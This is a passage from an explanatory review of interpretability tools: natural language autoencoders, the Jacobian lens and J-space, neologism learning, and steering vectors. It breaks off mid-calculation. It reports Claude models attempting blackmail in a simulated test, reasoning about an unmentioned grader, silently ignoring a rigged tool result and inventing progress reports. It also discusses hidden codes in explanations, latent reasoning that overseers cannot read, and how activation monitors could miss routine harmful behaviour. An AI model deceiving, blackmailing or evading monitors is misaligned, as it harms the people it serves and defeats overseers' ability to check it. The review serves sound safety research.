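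Even with these allowances, the score is little help in judging individual claims. Many of the facts may not have been in the activation, since Dingeto's probes were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. The summaries used in the warm start are full of specific examples, which may have taught the verbalizer to include details whether or not the activation contains them.

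*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tests a more extreme case by replacing the warm-start summaries for Qwen2.5-7B with entirely implausible statements. After training, the NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as one with a normal start, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The plausibility of an ordinary explanation therefore depends heavily on Claude's original guesses.

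More training does not reliably fix this either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every measure of usefulness improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about when a book was written. A developer who used the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with explanations that are less informative about the date.

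### Words that act as a private code

An NLA could also pass information through text in a way that people do not understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such hidden codes by rewriting explanations and measuring how accurately the reconstructor could still recover the activations. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or reordering their passages lowered the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes should have disrupted a code that relied on unusual phrasing or word order. Summarising the explanations lowered the score substantially, but summarising also removes ordinary information.

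Dingeto found another kind of code in small models trained on artificial stories. Every story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so the correct description was always known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her as at the market with a mirror, but the reconstruction was still nearly perfect. When Dingeto changed "mirror" to another object, the reconstruction got worse, so the reconstructor was relying on a false word.

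Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto trained another reconstructor without using the verbalizer's explanations. This reconstructor hardly depended on the false words but still depended on true claims. A similar pattern appeared in an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Its reconstructor depended on 48 per cent of the words that Dingeto checked, but only 6 per cent of those words were true.

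Paraphrasing would probably miss a code that gives ordinary words private meanings. If "mirror" has come to stand for a compass, a paraphrase keeps "mirror" and a French translation turns it into "miroir", and the reconstructor can still use either. The tests on the Claude NLAs are therefore stronger evidence against codes that depend on phrasing than against this kind. Nobody has shown that the Claude NLAs use words this way, and training a separate reconstructor would be a good way to check.

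### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A description with no codes or invented facts could still fail to explain what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that in this state the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation by giving enough information to distinguish it from others. The second part characterises it by describing what it does in the model.

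If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the first part alone, deleting the second part won't change the score. Replacing the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not change it either. The verbalizer is rewarded for any characterising clause that brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not the clause is true. To find out which account is right, researchers have to change the state and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the account predicts.

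The two features that both seemed to mean "green" showed the same difference between what a representation tracks and how the model uses it. The reconstruction score does not directly test how the model uses a representation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims matter more to the reconstruction, but this finding does not address use, because every claim they checked was about the input text. They say their results on confabulation may not apply to claims about the model's thinking.

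They also acknowledge that the verbalizer is a full language model, which can infer more than the activation contains, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. They advise treating explanations as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree, but point out that confirmation is hardest in the cases that matter most. A false claim about the input is easy to check against the transcript, but there may be no known answer for checking a claim about a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion in a real model.

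### Where explanations are still useful

NLAs have worked best when they suggested something researchers could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the explanations showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. This finding did not depend on every detail in the explanations being true.

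The researchers used a similar approach when Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's output. The correct answer to a sum was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and a separate method that traces the influence of features inside the model supported this account.

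Anthropic continues to use NLAs in its audits, as Bazzani and Mossing describe. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to help find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. An auditor can use such findings to decide what to investigate, and can compare how often a theme appears under different conditions. A single specific claim in an explanation is much weaker evidence, and a good reconstruction score does not make it stronger. Finding no worrying explanations is also poor evidence that a model is safe, because the verbalizer may have missed the relevant information or the auditor may have read the wrong positions.

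Šekrst and Geld suggest extending the rabbit experiment into a routine check for claims about what a state does. A researcher would edit the characterising clause, run both versions through the reconstructor and compare the results. If the reconstruction does not change, the score gives the clause no support, and the researcher should label the clause unverified. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts. Šekrst and Geld would require this check before a claim entered the record of a serious audit, but not for exploratory work. Since the rabbit edit worked only about half the time, a failed check would not show that a clause is false.

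An NLA may also be able to describe a concept without a name, because it can combine familiar words and training rewards any combination that improves the reconstruction. But Dingeto's results suggest that most of the score comes from conveying the general subject, so the nearest familiar phrase could score nearly as well as an exact description.

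## How much of a model's processing can be put into words

A natural language autoencoder writes fluent descriptions but invents many of the details. The Jacobian lens, which was used to swap "spider" for "ant", leaves less room for invention because it returns only a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say. It produces this list by multiplying an activation by a fixed table of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they also asked what the model does with representations it can put into words and what it does with the rest.

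### From an activation to a list of words

A small change to one number in an activation slightly changes the final-layer activations at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of a final activation for each unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier one. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the table has about 17 million entries. Let h(t) be the activation at one layer and position t. The lens for that layer is

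J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's main training data. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it. J therefore replaces all the remaining layers with a single multiplication. Each row of W_U J is the direction for one token, such as "spider".

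The averaging separates words the model could output from words it is about to output. Suppose adding a little of some direction raises the score of "8" by 2 in one passage about a spider's legs and the score of "Man" by 2 in one passage about comic books, but affects neither word elsewhere. It also raises the score of "spider" by 0.1 in every passage. Over 1,000 passages, the average effect is 0.002 for "8", 0.002 for "Man" and 0.1 for "spider". The effects that depend on context nearly vanish, while the effect on "spider" remains because it occurs in every passage. The average also includes later positions, so a word counts even if the model would output it only later.

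An experiment with implanted words shows the difference. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. While the model read this message, they added the direction for "lightning". The model named lightning only when it reached the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the planted word in most trials when the injection strength was suitable.

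Two older methods also turn activations into word lists. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, as if the remaining layers did nothing, and gives mostly noise in the earlier layers. The tuned lens fits a table for each layer to predict the model's final output as accurately as possible, which makes it unsuitable for tracing intermediate steps. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens returned "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards, while the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens can produce the answer from early clues because it is trained to predict it, whereas the Jacobian measures only the effect of a slight change to the current activation.

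### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some combination of token directions can reproduce almost any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together only a few token directions, usually no more than 25, each in a positive amount. An activation's J-space component is the sum closest to it, and the remainder is the part outside the J-space.

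The J-space component is small. At most positions, about 25 token directions are active, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. The component is also confined to part of the network. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92 they contain abstract words that persist from one position to the next, and in the last few layers they show the next token instead.

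When Opus 4.5 solves "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the readout at the last position shows the intermediate results before the answer. The number 21 ranks first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49, the model's answer, only near the end.

To test whether this small component matters, the researchers built representations of concepts without using the lens. For a concept such as a particular sport, they took the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into parts inside and outside the J-space. The part inside held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They did the same for the unspoken steps in two-step questions, where the part inside held 10 to 15 per cent. The table gives the percentage of trials in which swapping one concept for another had the intended effect.

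| Part swapped | Model asked to name an item it has thought of: new item among its top five answers | Two-step question: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88 | 60 |
| Part inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| Part outside the J-space | 5 | 28 |
| Part outside, with the J-space held at its original values | 0 | 6 |

The method partly guarantees the results in the first column, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The second column is more informative because the unspoken step never appears in the output. The last row suggests that even the modest effect of the part outside the J-space came mostly from later layers copying the concept back into it.

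Many different computations can use the same J-space representation. When the researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in the same way in several prompts, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Perhaps the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or represents them within it along directions that don't match their tokens.

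### What survives without it

The J-space does not control all of a model's processing, even when the relevant word appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's activations while it read questions about a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when told to, and it could still tell that someone had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" was in the readout during all of these tasks.

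The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten strongest token directions at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a given text, judging whether a review was positive, picking the odd one out, or telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It did far worse on translation, summaries, analogies, simple ciphers, sonnets and trivia questions without answer options, and scored below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on all of these.

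Suppressing the J-space changed the model's predictions much less on most words of ordinary text than on the two-step questions. Where it did matter, the model usually needed an overall idea of what it was reading, such as the subject of a medical paper. Without the J-space, its continuations were fluent but generic.

Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that a model can still do without the J-space "automatic" and the others "flexible". The labels fit many of the cases, but they partly restate the results. Answering a trivia question and choosing an answer from four options both require recall, and it is not obvious beforehand that only the first would need the J-space. The researchers say they cannot yet predict which tasks will need it.

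### The part outside

More than 90 per cent of the variance in activations therefore lies outside the J-space, but the evidence suggests that what the model represents there is mostly familiar concepts rather than ideas that can't be put into words. The things researchers have found the model using without the J-space include the length of a line, the tense of a passage and the language it is in. Most of the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space concern grammar and bookkeeping. When doing a routine task, the model stores these concepts in a form that it does not draw on for its reports.

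A model can often move information into a form it reports from when the original form is one it doesn't. The researchers gave Claude the same passage with two different questions. When they asked for the next word, Claude answered with an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The question therefore determined whether Claude made the label available.

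Variance is also a poor measure of how much a model is thinking about something. Most of the representation of a sport or a country also lies outside the J-space, even though the concept has a name. People may still be able to describe what lies outside the J-space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance from written explanations. The two figures come from different measures, and a reconstructor can fill in details that the text only implies, but the gap is too large to equate the J-space with everything that words can convey.

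People also recognise faces, parse sentences and keep their balance without being able to say how, as Dehaene and Naccache point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. In their field, the neuroscience of consciousness, whether someone can report a piece of information is a key test of whether it has entered what they call the global workspace, a system that makes it available to the rest of the brain. Gurnee and colleagues built the J-space around the same test. The test covers only what a system can say about itself. Physiologists can explain balance to people who could never have worked it out by introspection, and an interpretability researcher may likewise be able to explain a computation that the model cannot report.

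Dehaene and Naccache also warn against relying too much on reports. People invent reasons for choices they did not make, and Claude's false account of how it adds is similar. The model can talk about a representation in the J-space, but its account of its own reasoning may still be inaccurate.

The rest of the activation could still contain alien representations. But a representation can fall outside the J-space for many reasons, and in most known examples the reason is not that humans lack a concept for it.

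### What a list of tokens leaves out

The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss even common phrases. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". Gurnee and colleagues have a preliminary way to make directions for longer phrases. A readout also lists words without showing how they relate, so one containing "dog", "man" and "bite" does not show who bit whom.

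Some readouts make no sense to anyone. The researchers suggest that these may be noise, concepts that no single token names, or real content that people fail to recognise. Only the last could involve a new concept, and the lens is badly suited to finding one because it can only return pieces of text that people already write. An alien representation might produce a jumble of loosely related words or a readout that looks normal, and a researcher would have trouble telling either result from the method's ordinary failures.

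The early layers may look empty because they contain nothing the model could verbalise, or because the lens fails there, since it is approximating so many later layers at once. One experiment that doesn't depend on the lens suggests that there is a real change in the model around layer 38. The researchers gave Claude sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of two countries' input lists. As they changed the mixture, the activation in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could verbalise.

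Dehaene and Naccache question how to count what the J-space holds. Human working memory holds about three or four items. The J-space has 25 active tokens, but many of them are aspects of one idea, so it holds fewer than 25 separate items. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any point contained only about six of the words read so far, counting all the relevant layers, and just one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache discussed drafts with the Anthropic team, which ran some of its experiments in response, so their largely favourable commentary is not a fully independent check.

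Noise does more harm in interventions than in reading. A person can ignore a stray word in a list, but subtracting an inexact direction removes only part of a concept and disturbs others. The words can also mislead. In the simulated blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to keep the model from blackmail. That is plausible, but removing those directions also makes the words harder to write, and a model that never writes "this is a test" will not reason from that sentence, even if it recognised the test internally.

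The lens is more convincing as a source of hypotheses to test. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received invented results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Its answer ignored the results and reported progress that it had made up, which looked like a strange lapse. The lens's readout at the false results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attack. An investigator might not have thought of this explanation without the lens, and could then test it by other means.

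In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved lens, the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. The original averages the Jacobians from all positions equally, although some contribute mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate average for each group and combines these averages using learned weights. The weights mostly discard groups that give poor readouts. The new version also changes how the calculation traces influence back through the layers, and filters out spurious words afterwards. The result is still one table per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it revealed the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

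These changes deal with noise, but the output is still a list of tokens. They may also make unfamiliar concepts harder to find. Discarding readouts because they lack the expected word, or because nobody can make sense of them, could remove the few cases worth examining.

### Reasoning without writing

The J-space also shows reasoning that a model does while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", though the copied sentence contained no sign of the calculation.

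The number of layers in an ordinary transformer limits how many silent steps it can take in sequence. Information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and attention lets a position use what earlier positions computed at lower layers, but nothing passes back down. To go further, the model has to write a token, which then enters the lowest layer as input. This is why a chain of thought helps with hard problems and gives overseers something to read. The suppression experiments fit this account. Without its J-space, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once.

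Latent-reasoning models don't have to turn each intermediate step into a token. Some feed an activation from the end of one step directly into the next. Others run the same layers several times before producing a token. An activation can carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, whereas an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, though a model would not use all of them independently. The drawback is that overseers may have no written steps to check.

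Whether such a model would still have a readable J-space is uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude's internal format resembles its vocabulary because all its output must be in words, and predict that a model able to generate images might develop a visual part as well. On this view, a model that passes activations to itself would be under less pressure to keep its intermediate steps close to words. It might still work out 21, 42 and 49, but represent these numbers in an unfamiliar code. Training that rewards only the final answer would do nothing to keep that code readable.

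Even models that write a chain of thought need it less than earlier models did. Lindsey cites the silent problem-solving of Claude Mythos 5.2 and a report from OpenAI that overseers can learn less from the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding means that these models are hiding anything, since people who become good at arithmetic also stop writing down the steps. But overseers can no longer count on seeing the steps that a model doesn't need to write down.

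This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. For years it mainly tried to break networks into parts and explain how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

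The division between flexible and automatic processing is a specific reason for that caution. A monitor that reads the J-space is most likely to catch a plan that the model is still working out. If training had rewarded a harmful behaviour often enough to make it routine, the model might carry it out without using the J-space, just as it does when it breaks lines or continues a passage in Spanish.

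## Teaching people the model's concepts

The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders describe activations in words people already have, so they will probably describe a concept that has no word as a similar, familiar one. The alternative is to teach people the concept and give it a name. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any machine concept may be describable in ordinary English, but they want new words because such a description can be too long to think with. If people had to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one, they would struggle to form concepts like "courthouse" or "houseboat". A new word may also keep researchers from assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. For example, a unit that responds to positive reviews may not represent quite what people mean by "sentiment". But a name only lets people refer to a concept, and they still have to learn it.

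Teaching people a concept also tests how well a system can explain it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an older standard called ultra-strong machine learning, which requires a system to explain what it has learned in a form that measurably improves people's performance. In a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, people could not reliably work out a concept from examples, but they could apply it to new cases once they had the definition a program had learned. People who fail to learn a concept from examples may therefore still be able to learn it from an explanation.

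### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that explain why the search chooses one plan over another. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, chose different moves.

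For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. Let z⁺(t) be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) the activation after t moves of an inferior one. A concept is a list of weights v that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … so that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t

Minimising the sum keeps most of the weights at zero. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The comparison also needs a minimum gap, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy it. Suppose the preferred line's activations exceed the other line's by (2, 1), (1, −0.5) and (3, 0) at three successive steps, and the gap must be at least 1. The solution is v = (1, 0), which uses only the first activation, the one that is higher in the preferred line at every step.

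This procedure needs no human labels, but many of the vectors it finds represent known ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters. The first tested whether each vector's concept could be taught to another network. They collected other positions where the inequalities held to use as puzzles, trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

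The second filter tested for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, and from the same number of directions on human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares what people and AlphaZero play, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely use could pass.

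### Four grandmasters

The learners were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and afterward tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

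| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small. If each concept counts as one result, whole-number changes in this pattern give a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

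The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, so the second test was not systematically easier, but the players may have improved simply by learning to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas.

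They did make the comparison with the student networks. Students taught with puzzles on one concept learned that concept faster than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the first group also improved more on random positions. If lessons on one concept improve a network's play in general, they could do the same for a grandmaster.

### A concept or better moves

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defence around Black's king. A few moves later White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop and has the better position, but it would be losing if the pawn weren't on h6. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice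 in front of its own king.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, but admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. A graph of related human concepts links it to gaining space and recapturing material, which narrows it down but doesn't define it. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

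That player may have grasped what the puzzles have in common, or may have become more willing to consider detours and sacrifices. To find out which, researchers could ask players to sort new positions by whether the concept applies, or teach them one concept and test them on another. Without such a test, the study is fair evidence that top players can learn to predict AlphaZero's moves better, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts the vectors represent.

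A larger experiment on a much easier problem had the controls that the chess study lacked. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, asked 1,155 people to collect points by choosing ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach links worth 400 points each. Only one of the 600 people in populations without machines discovered it, while a learning program found it in less than five minutes.

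Another 15 populations included three such programs, but only in the first of five generations. People in each later generation chose a player from the previous one to watch and copy. Every network was new, so nobody could succeed by memorising moves. In nine of these populations, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. In each generation of the populations with programs, about 30 to 50 per cent of people mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach, compared with almost nobody in the populations without them.

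This is much better evidence that people learned an idea as well as a set of moves. But the idea of accepting a loss now for a larger gain later was already familiar. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy lasts among people only if they would rarely find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works.

### New words for a language model

A researcher can also add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and ask the model what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They trained only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for that token, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

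The training prompts were ordinary questions followed by a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new word. Each came with a response that had the wanted property and one that did not. There were 2,100 examples for each of seven simple properties. Let g(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of a response y. If y₁ is the wanted response and y₀ the ordinary one, training minimises the average of

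−log σ(β(g(y₁) − g(y₀))) − log σ(βg(y₁))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The first term rewards making the wanted response more likely relative to the ordinary one. Making both less likely could achieve that too, as long as the ordinary one fell further, so the second term rewards raising the wanted response itself.

The researchers then asked the model for synonyms of the new word, or for a description of the answers it calls for. They put the reply into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the behaviour returned. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples that the new prompt closes. Gemma's answers normally average 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples average 1.2, so a prompt that brings the average down to 15.8 closes 65 per cent of the gap.

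| Property | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The figure of 15.8 sentences comes from an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. Asked for synonyms, Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among the synonyms. Gemma made up the etymology, but "Give me a lack answer" made its answers much shorter. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it listed the ingredients in one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat." The same phrase cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

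Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this work, "lack" matches the new word's clipped tone better than an explicit request for a single sentence does. People would not use "lack" this way, but they recognize a familiar concept once they see the answers.

Some of the other odd synonyms seem to reflect the embedding a word started with as well as what the word came to do. The word for frequent use of "like" started training with the embedding of "single", and the synonyms Gemma gave for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

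The long descriptions have a different weakness. Gemini wrote each one by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and every question also asked Gemma to answer in the new style. Gemini could therefore have described the style from seeing it in the answers, even if Gemma had not described it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

A bad description can also get a high score. The word for wrong answers was trained on responses with factual errors and similar flaws, but its description was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. That instruction closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the word did, because the judge scored only how wrong the answers were. Putting a description back into a prompt is a good way to check that it has an effect, but researchers still need to compare the answers it produces with those the word produces.

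### Closer to a machine's own concept

In all seven cases, people chose the property first, so the model was learning a human concept. Two experiments came closer to teaching people one of the model's concepts. In the earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score its own responses and trained a word on the difference between its highest and lowest scores. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the model was asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for the opposite. The low-scoring answers were often refusals, so people can learn a little from them about what the model rates as bad.

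In the other experiment, the researchers trained a new word for responses to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can define this property but can't easily recognise it. With the new word in the prompt, 67 per cent of Gemma's responses had the property, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. Brevity may explain much of this result, since 63 per cent of the responses were also short. When the researchers asked for responses that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4 per cent were short and the success rate fell to 24 per cent, which was still higher than the 11 per cent with five examples. The researchers tested Gemma's descriptions only for the seven simple properties, so nobody has learned this concept from the model's description of it.

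Learned words do not always behave like ordinary ones either. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words for Mistral 7B, one for short answers and one for answers suited to children. The children's word closed 69 per cent of the gap when used alone, but only 23 per cent when used with the other word. When asked to describe it, the model sometimes produced made-up words, such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were probably failed attempts to write the new word.

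An embedding far from every known word may still have a simple meaning. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports a learned token that combines instructions, roughly as "and" does, but has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. Tokens for particular languages lie close to the languages' names, but their training also started from the words of their instructions.

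If researchers fine-tune the model along with the new token's embedding, the embedding may hold little of the token's meaning. In the original models tested in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), an English label for a reckless trait raised the odds of a reckless answer at least fiftyfold. The learned token raised them at most about fivefold in a Qwen model and not at all in a Gemma model. The token worked mainly through changes to the rest of the model, so researchers who studied only its embedding would miss most of what it means.

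### Which concepts people could learn this way

Both methods need a way to score the learner. In chess, AlphaZero's move can serve as the correct answer because AlphaZero is stronger than any person. If a language model had an unfamiliar way of deciding whom to trust, there might be no correct answers to score a learner against.

They also need many examples of a concept, which someone must collect before anyone can name or teach it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest training words on behaviour that people do not yet understand, but someone must notice the behaviour first. The AlphaZero method finds its own examples, but only for concepts that a sparse vector can represent linearly, and it assumes that one concept explains each plan. It would probably miss a concept stored along a curve, or one that matters only in combination with others.

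The teachability filter excludes more concepts, discarding any that a weaker version of AlphaZero does not learn from a modest set of puzzles. Passing the filter does not guarantee that people can learn a concept, because the student is a chess network with the same architecture as its teacher. An alien representation could therefore pass, and only trying to teach it to people would give any sign that it is alien. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve may be too hard for people, but each player saw only four worked examples of each and was given no description.

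Better teaching might help people learn these concepts. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk, names a new chess concept, and sets puzzles just beyond the student's current ability. The student could ask why another move fails, which the grandmasters could not do. This kind of teaching depends on the model's cooperation, and Kim and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might mislead its student. They recommend inspecting a model's internals directly when the stakes are high.

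## Controlling a representation without knowing what it means

People may never learn some of a model's concepts, or may not learn them before they have to decide how to use the model, but they might still be able to control the representations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Engineers can similarly change a model's behaviour with a vector whose meaning nobody knows. How much they should trust the vector depends on what they have checked.

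### What control requires

Suppose an engineer finds that adding a certain vector to a customer-service model's activations stops the model from inventing refund policies, but she doesn't know what the vector represents. She needs five things before relying on it.

| Requirement | Does it need a translation of the representation? |
|---|---|
| A way to find the same pattern again | No. A layer, a token position and a direction are enough |
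| A way to change it | No. The change is arithmetic |
| Specific effects, beyond general disruption | No, but she has to measure the model's other behaviour too |
| Stability in other contexts | No, but a translation would suggest which contexts to try |
| A criterion for the desired outcome | No, but she has to describe the outcome in human terms |

Researchers still use verbal descriptions before and after the intervention. To find a vector, they usually collect two sets of examples that differ in some property they can describe, though the model may distinguish the sets by something else. To judge the result, they need a description of the model's answers, such as "quotes only the published refund policy". That description can be clear even if the representation behind the answers is not.

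### Adding, removing and swapping

Researchers commonly get a vector v for a property by averaging the activations over examples that have the property, subtracting the average over examples that lack it, and scaling the result to length one. If the averages are (3, 5) and (0, 1), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8).

Now take an activation h = (3, 1). It contains v·h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 units of the feature. Steering with α = 2 gives

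h + αv = (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)

and raises the amount to 4.6. Ablation gives

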